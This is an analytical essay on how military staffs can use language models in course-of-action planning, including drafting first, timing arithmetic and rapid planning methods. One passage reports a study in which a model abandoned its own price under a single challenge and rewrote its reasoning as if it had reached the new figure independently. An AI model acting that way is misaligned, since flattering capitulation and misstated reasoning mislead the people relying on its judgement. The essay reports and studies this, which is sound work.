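| Mission analysis, alongside the staff's work | The commander's notes, perhaps with a rough concept | The judgement of the person who chooses the COA | The staff's thinking |
| Start of COA development | A private ten-minute sketch by each planner | The variety of ideas | Feasibility, because nobody has checked the sketches |
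| End of COA development | One agreed COA, with sketch and statement | The staff's freedom to reject the model's COA | Ideas the group dropped in order to agree |
| End of COA development, with more time | Two or three agreed COAs | A real choice between options | Time for the war game |
| Before the model fills in the plan | A human concept: the decisive operation and main effort | The main choice | The details, and any independent second opinion |

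The commander's analysis is the easiest place to start, since Army commanders already do one while the staff does its own. The written part can be short. The Center for Army Lessons Learned describes an "operational approach", the broad actions that should solve the problem, which planners record in words and drawings before detailed planning begins. The commander can compare this record with both the model's course of action and the staff's. Without it, the commander may remember the approach differently after reading a fluent plan.

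The commander's notes do little to help the staff, though, and sharing them early can do harm, because officers may find a colonel's early proposal harder to discard than a machine's. Unless the commander intends to direct a COA, it is better to hold the notes back until the planners have made their own sketches.

The private sketch comes after the mission analysis briefing and the commander's planning guidance, because planners would be guessing before then. Each planner works alone and writes down the decisive operation, who carries it out, roughly when, and the assumption most likely to be wrong. For a river crossing, the sketch might read: "2nd Battalion takes the north bridge at 0400 while 1st Battalion pins the enemy reserve. This assumes the bridge can carry tanks." Ten minutes should be enough to write that, though the figure is an untested estimate.

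When planners work alone first, an unusual idea has more chances to appear. Suppose the best crossing is a ford upstream rather than the obvious bridge, and each of six planners has a one-in-five chance of thinking of it. If they think independently, the chance that at least one does is 74 per cent (1 − 0.8⁶). The true figure would be lower, because the planners have read the same order and attended the same schools, but it would probably fall further if all six had first read a polished plan for the bridge.

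An agreed COA takes the staff much further, because they can war-game it, or turn it into an order if the network fails. The model's COA can then serve as the second option that the Army's comparison step needs. Schmitt and Klein observed in *A Recognitional Planning Model* (1999) that staffs told to consider three COAs often wrote two inadequate ones as fillers. A model's COA is unlikely to be worse than those, so using it may improve on current practice.

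A staff with days to plan might reasonably write a full set of options by hand. If it had only one day, it would spend much of that effort on filler options and have little time left to weigh the model's proposal.

In the last arrangement, people choose the decisive operation and the main effort, and the model works out unit tasks, timings, fires and supply. COA-GPT's second test instruction similarly told the model which unit should take a bridge. But a model told to complete a plan for the north bridge will usually produce one, even if the south bridge is better. The staff may also know its own plan less well. Schmitt and Klein saw much of the understanding gained in planning disappear each time one section handed a plan to another. Units carrying out a plan often ignored the planners' documents because they did not understand the logic behind them. Having a model work out the details adds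 a similar handover.

### Using the model for facts and tables first

A staff that waits to ask the model for a COA can still use it during mission analysis. The model can pull the stated tasks out of the higher headquarters' order, build a table of unit strengths, list deadlines and put the results into the Army's format. An officer can check each of these against its source.

Facts and proposals are easy to confuse, however. The amount of fuel a battalion holds is a fact, but an implied task is often a proposal. If the model lists "seize the north bridge" as an implied task, it has already chosen a crossing site. The enemy's most likely plan is also a judgement, and it influences every later decision. A workable rule is to ask the model only for things an officer could mark right or wrong from the order, the map or a table. Somebody still has to read the whole order, because people tend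 not to look for what a machine has left out.

Steinbach and Bergstrom divide the work similarly in *Giving Time Back to the Rifle Company*. The two Marine lieutenants built a planning tool for companies and platoons. It measures distances and bearings, draws the safety limits around each weapon's fire and redraws the graphics when the plan changes. By design, it makes no tactical decisions, such as where to put a supporting machine gun or how to sequence an assault. One of their earlier planning sessions took nearly eight hours over two days in an ordinary mapping program. They report that the tool saved their company and its platoons several hours in each of two exercises.

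They have a financial interest in the tool and give no measurements, and a rifle company's planning is much simpler than a brigade's. But their account is a reminder that a staff can save time without asking software for a plan. For distances, bearings and fuel, ordinary software is also safer than a language model, which may guess, as Donovan did at the Army War College.

The staff can also protect itself by writing the criteria for judging COAs before any COA exists. The Center for Army Lessons Learned lists these criteria among the products of mission analysis, the step before COA development. If the staff writes them after reading the model's COA, it may pick criteria that the COA happens to meet.

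### Why a short draft may be enough

Gary Klein, a psychologist who has studied firefighters and military officers, found that experienced people under pressure rarely lay out several options and score them. They recognise the situation as a kind they have seen before, and a workable action comes to mind. Then they imagine carrying it out. If it seems to work, they go ahead, and if it nearly works, they adjust it. They look for another option only when the first one fails. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making.

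Schmitt and Klein turned the idea into a planning method. The commander and no more than five or six trusted advisers work out the mission and a rough COA at the same time, because trying out a solution helps them understand the problem. While preparing the order, the staff tests the COA, assigns tasks to units and war-games that one COA against several enemy plans. If a planner thinks of a better COA along the way, the commander can adopt it, adapt it, reject it or have the staff develop both.

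The method came from watching Army, Navy and Marine command posts, from battalions up to a joint air headquarters. Planners generally knew very quickly which course of action they preferred, and often said the idea came to them complete. In an earlier study of a Marine regimental command post, Klein, Schmitt and others found that the commander produced better options than the staff in a fraction of the time. An Army division planning cell of four officers wrote a fragmentary order, which changes an order already in force, in 35 minutes. The officers already knew the situation, so their task was easier than planning from a new mission.

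If most of the important choices come this early, the staff can record them in a ten-minute sketch. They then spend the remaining hours testing whether the idea works and turning it into tasks.

Schmitt and Klein's evidence is weaker than their conclusions suggest, because they observed exercises and offer no controlled comparison of their method with the standard one. They never saw a war game invalidate a COA, which they take as a sign that earlier analysis had already removed the bad ones. It could also mean that staffs had stopped looking for reasons to drop a plan their commander liked. Either way, the first concept usually becomes the final plan with some changes, so it matters a good deal whether an officer or a model wrote it.

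They also thought that automation could help work out the details and write the documents, but was unsuited to generating the COA, which needed a "spark of creativity". They were writing about the software of 1999, and the Air Force's experiments showed that current models can write a passable concept, so their objection no longer holds as stated. Their division of labour still describes the arrangement in which people choose the concept and the model completes it.

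### Thunholm's tests in Sweden

Peter Thunholm, a Swedish Army lieutenant colonel and psychologist, has run a controlled test of a short method. In *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* ("a step towards a prescriptive model for military tactical decision-making", 2000), he criticised the Swedish Army's standard procedure. It had 21 steps, and officers learned to write three fairly detailed courses of action for their own side and at least two for the enemy. He thought they spent too much time building and scoring alternatives that could not capture a changing battle, and too little time understanding the situation.

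His replacement, Planning Under Time Pressure, builds on Schmitt and Klein's method but tries to allow for the biases that laboratory research has found in human decisions. Planners first work out what they must accomplish. They then assess the situation, sketch one or more concept courses of action and define what would count as success. After that, they develop a plan in detail, war-game it and decide. A quicker version leaves out the separate step of generating concepts.

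*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarises two experiments that compared the shorter method with the standard one. Participants decided significantly faster with the shorter method, and the quality of their decisions was no different on average in one experiment and higher in the other. They were also more confident in their decisions and felt less time pressure. They rated the shorter method 5.1 for planning in realistic conditions, against 2.7 for the standard one. Thunholm was testing his own design, and his summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the time saving. It also does not separate the effect of writing fewer COAs from that of the other changes.

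He also found that people varied widely in when they settled on a COA, and that 90 per cent did so before the procedure called for a decision. A staff officer who intends to keep an open mind until the analysis is complete will probably settle on a COA sooner. If the model's COA is on the screen in those early minutes, the officer will see it while still making up their mind. A short sketch made first records the officer's preference before the model can influence it.

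In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people who had under seven minutes alone before consulting the model did badly. But they had to read seven documents in that time, and nobody asked them to write down a decision, so the result seems to be weak evidence against short drafts. Planners who have just finished mission analysis already know the material, so they should get more done in ten minutes.

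A sketch based on recognising a similar earlier situation can carry over assumptions from it. Bryant's (2005) *Concepts for intuitive and abbreviated planning procedures*, a review of existing research for Canada's defence research agency, favours choosing a single course of action early, with the commander leading, but also recommends explicitly analysing assumptions. The review did not test this combination. For a ten-minute sketch, the analysis could be as simple as naming the one assumption that would wreck the plan if it were false.

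### Staffs without much experience

Klein's account depends on planners having experience that lets them recognise a situation. Few serving officers have fought an enemy division, and many have planned against one only in exercises. *The 7-Step Model*, a defence of the Army's standard process, points out that the Army promotes officers into new positions regardless of their experience and expects to meet unknown enemies who use unfamiliar tactics. It finds merit in recognition-based planning but recommends that the Army keep teaching junior leaders the seven steps. Thunholm's summary doesn't report whether less experienced planners did as well with the short method as more experienced ones.

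An inexperienced staff's first idea may be whatever worked in the last exercise, and the model may produce a better one. But that staff is also the least able to tell when the model is wrong, as the least experienced radiologists were in the mammogram experiment. It probably gains most from a sketch by one experienced person, such as the commander or deputy. Its members can still write down what they would do and what they don't know, and the list of what they don't know may be more useful.

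In a related argument about training, Steinbach and Bergstrom write that a leader who cannot plot a position or measure a bearing by hand cannot notice when software gets it wrong. They compare this to learning arithmetic before using a calculator. The comparison fits tactics less well, because tactical problems have no single correct answer, but it supports having staffs draft by hand in training even if they sometimes skip it in operations.

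### Keeping the staff's draft out of the prompt

The model should write its own COA before it sees the staff's. If it sees the staff's first, its COA may drift towards theirs, as GPT-4's diagnoses did towards the physicians' in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef studied the same problem on a much larger scale in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*. They asked two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to set the launch price of a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make, and collected more than 350,000 recommendations. Without a suggested price, Claude typically chose $65 and GPT $58. The researchers then suggested a price from $10 to $1,000 and attributed it to a source such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey. In some runs the suggestion was in the original request. In others it came after the model had named its own price, in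 a message that also asked whether the model was sure.

When the suggestion came first, it pulled both models' prices towards it, but less plausible suggestions had a weaker pull. When it came afterwards, GPT revised its price cautiously, while Claude often moved almost exactly to the suggested price after one challenge and rewrote its justification as though it had reached that price independently. If one challenge did not settle the price, the researchers repeated it. Claude still rejected $10 in 87 per cent of the remaining conversations, but rejected $160 in only 19 per cent, although the brief placed the shirt in a $40–95 category. Making the brief vaguer or leaving out financial information changed these patterns little.

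The paper is a manuscript submitted to a journal, the two models are the smaller versions in their families, and a price is much simpler than a plan. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also cite earlier work in which models kept their first answers, so a staff can't assume that its own model will behave like either of theirs. But a pricing question, like the choice of a COA and unlike a trivia question, has several defensible answers, so a model can find reasons for almost any of them.

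Getting the model's answer first is therefore not enough to protect a staff. If an officer then types "Are you sure? The colonel prefers the north bridge" into the same conversation, the model may agree and give new reasons, and the staff may mistake this for a second opinion. Claude generally gave more weight to suggestions from more credible sources, so mentioning the colonel could make the model more likely to agree. The staff should save the first answer unchanged and compare the drafts outside that conversation.

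The staff's draft can also reach the model by accident. A tool that searches shared folders or stores earlier conversations could retrieve the sketches without anyone pasting them in. The staff needs to take the same care with the commander's guidance. The prompt must include the intent and the limits on the operation for the output to be useful, but it can leave out which COA the commander expects.

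### Putting the two drafts side by side

The comparison works best as a list of decisions, because two COAs that look different on a map may share the same main choice. Someone who did not draw the staff's COA should run it if possible, since people tend to defend their own work. For the river crossing, the list might look like this (the details are invented):

| Decision | Staff's draft | Model's draft | What the staff did, and why |
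|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive operation | 2nd Battalion takes the north bridge | Same | Kept it. Neither draft shows that the bridge carries tanks, so scouts will check tonight |
| Start time | 0400 | 0200 | Changed to 0200. The moon sets at 0130, which the staff had overlooked |
| Reserve | One tank company | None | Kept it. The model's plan has no force left to meet a counter-attack |
| Refuelling | Before crossing | After crossing | Kept it. On the supply officer's figures, the tanks would run dry on the far bank |

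The row where both drafts agree deserves as much attention as the others because the staff and the model may share a blind spot, as the students and the model did about Taiwan in the War College policy exercise.

Each reason should refer to the mission. Reasons such as "the model recommended it" and "we had already drawn it that way" give the commander nothing to check. When a model cites doctrine, an officer should check that the doctrine fits the ground, because a real source can make wrong advice more convincing. Officers can settle questions of distance, fuel and timing with ordinary calculations.

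Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to treat a model's output as a synthesis of their possible blind spots. The moonset in the table is an example. After merging the drafts, the staff can open a new conversation and ask for the plan's weaknesses without saying who wrote it. The model will probably list some whether or not they are serious, so the staff has to check those too.

The same list still helps when the commander wants the model to complete a human concept. The staff can use one conversation to generate a separate COA from the higher headquarters' order alone, and another to fill in the commander's concept. The staff then has something independent to compare with the completed plan.

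### The case for letting the model draft first

Wilcox and Metcalf argue for thinking first partly for accuracy and partly because the person who briefs the plan has to answer for it. They therefore want planners to stop and work without the language model whenever it starts to weaken their understanding of the plan or the mission. The argument from responsibility doesn't depend on the evidence from their two exercises.

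Wilcox and Metcalf disagree with people who want software to do much more. Some are researchers who believe the staff structure inherited from Napoleon's time may no longer suit modern war. Others speculate that commanders will end up carrying out valid strategies that no human can understand. Wilcox and Metcalf reply that language models still calculate and reason about terrain too unreliably to make staff decisions on their own. They concede that the technology is improving, so this part of their argument may not last.

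The model-first case is harder to answer if the model's COA is only a starting point, as the software's answers were for First Lieutenant Nguyen in the Air Force's DASH 3. Physicians who began with GPT-4 did at least as well as those who wrote their own answers first, and hurried essay writers did better with the model from the start. Because a model can supply a tentative concept in seconds, supporters could also cite Schmitt and Klein, who want one as early as possible so that subordinate units can begin their own planning.

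Schmitt and Klein valued more than speed. In their method, the early concept comes from the most experienced person in the headquarters, who can explain it and rework it when conditions change. A staff that starts from a model's COA also has an early concept but has to reconstruct the reasons for it.

The two sides disagree mainly about how good the model's main choices are compared with those of a particular staff on a particular kind of mission, and a headquarters can test some of this itself. It could keep the private sketches and the model's first answers from exercises, remove the names, and ask experienced trainers to judge them. If the trainers regularly judged the model's concepts better, the staff's own draft would still give the staff a fallback and a better grasp of the plan, but there would be less reason to expect it to lead to a better COA.

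## How many hours does drafting first cost?

A staff with 24 hours' warning has eight hours to plan and write its order. Writing one course of action (COA) before reading the model's will take the staff about half an hour longer than starting from the model's COA. If one planner runs the model while the others draft, the staff may lose no time, but its planners do more work. These are estimates based on assumed times, because the published timings cover only parts of the job.

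### The arithmetic for one COA

The total depends on three times:

- h, the time the staff takes to write its own COA
- m, the time it takes to load the model, run it and check its answer
- r, the time it takes to edit the model's COA or merge it with the staff's

Suppose each of them is 30 minutes.

| Order of work | Formula | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | m + r | 60 min |
| Staff first, in sequence | h + m + r | 90 min |
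| Staff first, with the model running in parallel | max(h, m) + r | 60 min |

The last formula uses the longer of h and m, because the merge can't begin until both drafts are ready.

Drafting before consulting the model adds h, however fast the model is. Thirty minutes is only about 6 per cent of eight hours, but it comes out of course of action (COA) development, for which the Army's timetable allows 96 minutes. Drafting first reduces the spare time in that step from the 36 minutes left by model-first drafting to six. A staff that had set aside a quarter of its time for surprises would have only 72 minutes for the step and would overrun by 18 minutes if it drafted first.

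Thirty minutes is a short time to write a COA, though it is close to the 32 minutes per COA that a staff gets if it develops three in the Army's 96 minutes. In an Australian defence study, *Constrained Planning and Wargame Performance in Military and Civilian Teams* (2003), teams had 20 minutes to plan a COA before each session of a war game. The researchers set that limit, so it doesn't show how long a good COA takes.

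### Keeping the model's answer sealed

The parallel run protects the staff only if the planners drafting can't see the model's answer. After the commander has given planning guidance, one planner, the operator, takes the higher headquarters' order and the unit data to a separate workstation. The operator loads and runs the model, checks what one person can check, and saves the result where the others won't see it. Meanwhile, the rest of the team drafts. At a fixed time both sides save their work, and then the operator shows the team the model's course of action.

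Drafting first takes more labour than the elapsed time suggests. Suppose the team has six planners and all of them take part in the merge. Under model-first drafting, the operator works for half an hour and then all six merge for half an hour, which takes 3.5 person-hours. The sealed run takes 6 person-hours, because the other five also spend half an hour drafting when they would otherwise have refined the picture of the enemy or helped with the current fight. The draft also lacks the operator's expertise, so the operator shouldn't be the only person on the team who understands artillery or fuel.

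Checking the model's COA without revealing it to the staff is harder. An operator who asks the logistics officer whether the tanks can refuel on the far bank reveals part of the plan. A check that needs specialists therefore has to wait until they finish drafting. Suppose the operator loads and runs the model in 10 minutes while the staff drafts, and the check with specialists takes 20. The staff then spends 30 minutes drafting, 20 checking and 30 merging, for a total of 80 minutes. That is 20 more than if it had started from the model's COA.

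### A ten-minute sketch or three full COAs

The table keeps m and r at 30 minutes and changes only what the staff writes. It assumes that the whole team works on three COAs in turn, for 30 minutes each. The percentages are shares of the eight hours.

| What the staff writes | h | In sequence | Sealed parallel run | Extra labour in the sealed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute sketch | 10 min | 70 min (adds 10, or 2%) | 60 min (adds nothing) | 50 person-minutes |
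| One COA | 30 min | 90 min (adds 30, or 6%) | 60 min (adds nothing) | 2.5 person-hours |
| Three COAs | 90 min | 150 min (adds 90, or 19%) | 120 min (adds 60, or 12.5%) | 7.5 person-hours |

Developing three courses of action (COAs) takes longer than the Army's 96-minute allowance either way. The staff could split into three teams to bring the drafting time, h, back to 30 minutes, but each team would have two people, and the staff would have to merge four plans in half an hour.

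Developing three COAs probably takes longer than the table shows, because the staff also has to war-game and compare them. Schmitt and Klein's single-COA method gives a rough check. A 2004 article in Military Review puts the gain in planning tempo from Thunholm's Swedish variant at about 20 per cent. It also describes a two-week experiment at Fort Leavenworth in 2003, in which an improvised brigade staff estimated that Schmitt and Klein's original method took at least 30 per cent less time than the full military decision-making process. If planning takes eight hours, those gains would save between 80 minutes and nearly two and a half hours, while the table adds only 60 minutes for going from one COA to three.

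The Fort Leavenworth staff also found the electronic tools for sharing a COA slow and frustrating. They concluded that a hand-drawn sketch was enough until they could prepare a detailed electronic map, which is a good reason to do a ten-minute sketch on paper.

### Measured times for the model

Generating a COA takes almost none of the 30 minutes assumed for m, as the Air Force's DASH experiments showed, so a faster model would hardly shorten the total. The best timing of the check comes from CADET, an older, rule-based planner. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) describes how CADET turned a COA sketch into a synchronisation matrix, a table that coordinates the units' actions over time. In an experiment from the early 2000s, CADET ran for less than two minutes per plan. A retired officer then spent about 20 minutes reviewing and editing each matrix,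 and changed no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the entries. The check therefore took at least ten times as long as the computing, even with very little to correct.

Nine serving officers graded the results without knowing that software had produced any of them. CADET's matrices averaged 4.2 out of 10 and those of human staffs 4.4, a negligible difference given how widely the grades varied. Ground and colleagues put the labour at 0.4 person-hours for CADET and about 16 for a staff, though observers of planning exercises estimated the 16 rather than timing it. A companion paper, *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016), adds that CADET's figure excludes the time taken to enter the sketch and statement, on the grounds that a digital headquarters would receive them electronically. CADET also started from a COA that people had already chosen, so its times apply better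 to a model that fills in a human concept than to one that writes its own.

In a Staff College test described in Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), two students spent an hour setting up a group of AI agents and another hour producing a mission analysis briefing. Fourteen students doing the same work by hand took about five hours. The article rates the AI briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. The AI briefing had no risk assessment, which the article attributes to the agents' instructions. Filling these gaps would add to the two hours, but a unit that has already built its agents doesn't need to repeat the first hour.

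A doubtful answer can also mean more checking. In one Staff College war game, the staff reran a turn three times to test the model's loss figures, though Small Wars Journal doesn't report how long that took.

The next table keeps h and r at 30 minutes and varies m.

| Time for the model (m) | Example | Model first | In sequence | Sealed parallel run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | A prepared tool and a quick look at the answer | 35 min | 65 min | 60 min |
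| 30 min | The assumption so far | 60 min | 90 min | 60 min |
| 60 min | The students' hour of producing the briefing | 90 min | 120 min | 90 min |
| 120 min | The same, with an hour of set-up | 150 min | 180 min | 150 min |

The sealed run adds no time as long as the model takes at least as long as the staff. If the model is faster, the staff's draft causes the delay, and with m at five minutes the sealed run adds 25 minutes. Better software therefore makes drafting first appear to add more time. However, a staff could also get m down to five minutes by not checking the model's output. With m at two hours, the model itself takes too long, and the staff would do better to write its COA without one.

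The merging time, r, is the least certain of the three. The formulas give it the same value in every case, but comparing two plans may take longer than editing one, and every extra minute would lengthen even the sealed run. The little evidence available suggests that drafting first adds less time than the draft itself takes. In the timed alien-medicine puzzles, an unaided answer took 44 seconds, but Swaroop and colleagues found that answering first added only 14 seconds, about a third as long. Much of that saving must come from reading the puzzle only once. A staff may save less, because it has done its reading in mission analysis before either draft begins. If it saved the same proportion, a 30-minute draft would add about 10 minutes.

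### Finding the half-hour elsewhere

A staff can recover the time it spends on its own draft by using a model for other work. The 3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team of the 101st Airborne Division did roughly this during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, says in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that the brigade used language models to support mission analysis and help write orders, but not to develop courses of action. Bell thinks that the models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and that developing courses of action needs a skilled staff.

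The brigade issued a warning order less than half an hour after receiving the division's order, and spent more time on war-gaming. Bell said a brigade usually publishes its defensive order at about the time the enemy's reconnaissance arrives. This time the battalions finished 72 hours ahead. They built every planned obstacle, rehearsed, and then added more obstacles. The defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots.

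This is the commander's own account of one exercise, and Breaking Defense gives no figures for a brigade working without the tools. Still, it is one of the few accounts of a real brigade staff using language models throughout its planning. If it is right, a brigade can write its COAs by hand and still get its orders out early. His verdict on COA development is about language models that the brigade had added doctrine to. Henley reports that the tools teams built for the task in the Air Force's DASH 3 did take routes and fuel into account.

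### When the extra time pays for itself

Whether half an hour is worth spending depends on what it prevents. In hours alone, drafting first pays when:

fall in the chance of carrying a flawed plan forward × hours lost if the staff finds the flaw late > hours added

Suppose drafting first adds 0.5 hours and discovering a serious flaw late adds 4 hours. Drafting first then saves time on average only if it lowers the chance of carrying a flawed plan forward by more than 12.5 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 4). If 30 in 100 plans would otherwise go forward with a serious flaw, drafting first would have to reduce that to 17 or fewer.

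The Army's schedule allows a total of four hours for COA development, analysis, comparison and approval. A staff loses those four hours if it discovers the flaw just as it starts to write the order and has to go back to the start of COA development. It would then issue its order at hour 12 instead of hour 8, leaving its subordinate units 12 hours instead of 16. Few commanders would accept that, so in practice the staff would patch the plan and leave some of the flaw uncorrected.

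Flaws do less harm when a staff finds them early. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of finding a flaw late must fall to make up for the time that drafting first adds.

| When the staff finds the flaw | Time to redo | 10 min added | 30 min added | 60 min added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the war game begins | 1.6 h | 10 | 31 | 63 |
| As it starts to write the order | 4 h | 4 | 12.5 | 25 |
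| After it has issued the order | 5.6 h | 3 | 9 | 18 |

A second attempt usually goes faster than the first, which would raise all these thresholds. The bottom row also omits the work that battalions and companies would have to redo, and including it would lower that row's thresholds.

Drafting first also adds less than half an hour on average, because a staff that rejects the model's COA has to write its own anyway. If that happened 30 per cent of the time, the average added time would be 21 minutes, and the threshold for a flaw found at the order-writing stage would drop from 12.5 points to about 9. This saving can never make up for all the time spent drafting, because a 30-minute draft saves at most 30 minutes, and only when the staff needs it.

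### How big a fall is realistic?

Drafting first lowers the chance of discovering a flaw late by the share of the model's plans that are flawed, multiplied by the extra share of those flaws a staff catches because it drafted first. With the DASH 2 tool whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, a staff would have to catch 42 more of every 100 flawed plans to lower the chance by 12.5 points (0.30 × 0.42). With the best tool in DASH 3, at 97 per cent, even catching every flawed plan would lower it by only 3 points. Half an hour of drafting would then save time only if a late discovery set the staff back almost 17 hours, twice the total staff time.

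Experiments on volunteers suggest that drafting first reduces the chance of passing on an AI's mistake by much less than 12.5 points. When people solved the alien puzzles under a timer, answering first cut the share of poor advice they followed by 15 points. Poor advice came up on 40 per cent of the puzzles, so the overall chance of passing on a mistake fell by about 6 points. In the meal-photograph experiment, forcing functions cut overreliance by 16 points and the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so the overall fall was 4 points. Both figures slightly overstate the benefit of drafting first, because people who rejected the AI's wrong answer sometimes gave a wrong answer of their own.

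If the 6-point effect held for a staff, drafting for 30 minutes before consulting the model would take more time than it saved in every row of the table. A ten-minute sketch would save time overall when the flaw would otherwise surface at the order-writing stage or later, as long as the sketch protects as well as a full answer, which is untested. The sealed run would always save time by the clock because it adds no delay, but it would use more labour than it saved. It takes 2.5 extra person-hours, and a flaw that makes six planners redo four hours of work wastes 24, so the effect would have to be about 10 points to break even.

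The 6-point figure is not an estimate for a staff, however. The volunteers worked alone on puzzles with a right answer, and six officers would catch some flaws that a single volunteer would miss. But groups have weaknesses too. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress*, an older study of tactical decision aids, found that an aid helped individuals by improving their reading of the situation, while groups with an aid tended to recommend risky COAs that were unlikely to succeed. The study did not vary whether people thought for themselves first, so it supports concern about aided groups but does not show that a draft would help them.

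Military writing offers opinions on how much time drafting first might save. Some of the officers at Fort Leavenworth remembered suffering under inadequate plans that inexperienced staff members had started. According to Military Review, it seemed better to spend 20 minutes at the beginning settling on a base course of action than 10 hours later fixing inadequate plans. Taken literally, those figures mean the 20 minutes would break even if they lowered the chance of needing the 10 hours of repairs by only 3.3 percentage points. But the 10 hours is as much a figure of speech as a measurement, and the 20 minutes were the commander's, with no model involved.

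The same staff also ran a "premortem", a session devoted to finding a plan's critical weaknesses, in every round of planning, and moved it earlier each time. Most participants found it useful, although the experiment did not measure how many flaws it caught. A staff could hold a premortem on the model's COA without writing its own draft. If 20 minutes of premortem caught as many flaws as 30 minutes of drafting, the premortem would save 10 minutes.

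### What the rule leaves out

The rule measures only hours, but the worst flaws in a plan cause casualties, which can't be converted into staff time. An example is a bridge that can't carry tanks, if nobody notices before the attack. A commander may reasonably spend more hours on drafting than it saves to lower the chance of that kind of error. It makes sense to spend the drafting time on choices where a mistake would kill people, such as the crossing site, and to accept the model's answer on choices that are easy to change later.

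The rule also doesn't account for the harm delay can do. The enemy may use the extra half-hour to finish a minefield or close a gap in its line. The Center for Army Lessons Learned opens its planning handbook with General Patton's preference for a good plan carried out now over a perfect one next week. But the handbook's foreword also warns that when a staff doesn't know the steps well, early planning errors cause more and more trouble as planning continues.

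The rule counts every bad plan that drafting first stops, but leaves out the sound suggestions that the staff rejects because it is attached to its own draft, as the radiologists who judged first did. The officers at Fort Leavenworth showed little of this attachment. When a new order forced drastic changes, they replanned without the usual signs of clinging to work they had already done. Having one base COA and expecting to revise it may have helped.

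The largest omission from the hour count is the understanding a staff gains by planning. The handbook says that what a staff learns while planning has great value, even though no plan can predict events. Ground and colleagues came across the same point by accident when users had trouble following the matrix that CADET produced, although its format was familiar. They suggest that a matrix may work mainly as shorthand for one's own thinking, and less well for presenting somebody else's. A staff that accepts the model's COA in an hour may later need some of the saved time to work out the reasons behind the plan.

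Drafting isn't the only way to gain that understanding. In *Designing AI Integration*, Noll and McConnell (2026) describe a Staff College group that had no intelligence officer. It used the language model Claude to help judge which of five plans the enemy was following, feeding it 40 reports in turn and arguing with its conclusions. Claude gave less weight than the students did to bridging equipment on one of the enemy's routes, and they let its assessment stand as a contrary view. Noll and McConnell say that having to prove the model wrong deepened the students' grasp of the situation, but they were reporting on their own exercise and did not measure the learning or the time it took. The time for such an argument counts toward r in the formulas, and a staff that wants the benefit should allow more than 30 minutes for it.

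## What changes when the operation must start within six hours?

When an operation must start within six hours, a staff rarely has time to write a full course of action (COA) and then compare it with a model's. The human draft has to be a ten-minute sketch, usually the commander's, or come from a plan the unit wrote and rehearsed earlier. The Marine Corps and the Army both have fast planning methods, older than language models, that work much like this.

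### Two hours of staff time, or one

The Army's published planning timetable doesn't cover operations that start within six hours. The table extends it, using the one-third rule and the Army's usual 20 per cent share for COA development. The last two columns show how much of the total staff time each kind of draft would take.

| Warning time | Staff time | COA development | 30-minute draft | Ten-minute sketch |
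|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 8 h | 96 min | 6% | 2% |
| 6 hours | 2 h | 24 min | 25% | 8% |
| 3 hours | 1 h | 12 min | 50% | 17% |

With six hours' warning, a 30-minute draft takes longer than the whole course-of-action development step. With three hours' warning, the same draft leaves the staff half an hour to read the order, test the plan and write its own order. A ten-minute sketch just fits in both cases.

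Starting from the model's COA doesn't solve the problem when the operation is three hours away. If running and checking the model takes 30 minutes and editing its COA takes another 30, as estimated earlier, that uses the entire hour available for planning. A unit that wants a model's help this quickly has to load its maps, equipment data and procedures beforehand.

### The Marine Corps' six-hour method

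The rapid response planning process is mainly for Marine expeditionary units, which deploy aboard ships and handle crises such as evacuations and disaster relief. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026) gives a sample timeline, which units normally adapt:

| Time since the order arrived | What the Marines do |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:30 | Senior leaders analyse the mission and set the commander's intent |
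| 0:30–0:50 | They brief the wider staff and send out warning orders |
| 0:50–1:10 | Planners develop one or more COAs |
| 1:10–1:30 | The staff war-games and compares the COAs, and the commander decides |
| 1:30–3:00 | The staff writes the order |
| 3:00–4:00 | The mission commander briefs the plan to those who will carry it out |
| 4:00–6:00 | Units drill and make final preparations |

A slower timeline from The Lightning Press, a publisher of military reference books, allows an hour to develop courses of action, typically three, and puts the decision at about two and a half hours. A 30-minute draft would fit within that hour but would exceed the 20 minutes allowed in the Marine Corps' own sample timeline.

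The order in the sample timeline is ready after three hours, which is half the available time rather than a third. This works for the Marines because the units that will carry out the mission start preparing long before the order is ready. The units' planners can watch the senior leaders' first meeting on the ship's closed-circuit television. If the mission is to recover a downed aircrew, the aviation unit prepares its standard set of aircraft while the ground force draws ammunition from a standard list, which is already stored in an accessible part of the magazine.

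Most of the planning happens before the crisis. During training, the unit plans and rehearses the missions it is likely to receive, and its written procedures for each mission include the forces, equipment lists and parts of the landing plan. The U.S. Marine Corps also wants planning teams to keep the same members throughout training and deployment, and warns that units without well-rehearsed procedures need more time for every step. An Army brigade therefore could not simply copy the timetable.

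Once Marine planners have briefed the COAs, each staff officer independently estimates each COA's strengths, risks and shortfalls, using a prepared list of points to consider. The mission commander must speak last to avoid influencing the others. A staff that wants a model's opinion of the COAs could likewise read it only after the officers have given theirs.

The best-known example of an adapted plan is the response to the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Rapid Planning for the Maritime Component Commander* (2013), the 22nd Marine Expeditionary Unit adapted its existing relief plan and was notably faster than other parts of the task force. But the Marines arrived a few days after the earthquake, which left enough time for ordinary deliberate planning. The case therefore supports keeping prepared plans but did not test the six-hour timeline. The article recommends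 that Navy headquarters adopt the method but gives no planning times for Haiti.

### Changing an order that already exists

The Army's rapid decision-making and synchronization process is for a unit that already has an order, but events no longer match it. In *Bridging the Chasm*, which compares the Army's 1997 and 2012 planning doctrine, Ike traces the process partly to critics who said that the full military decision-making process (MDMP) was too slow.

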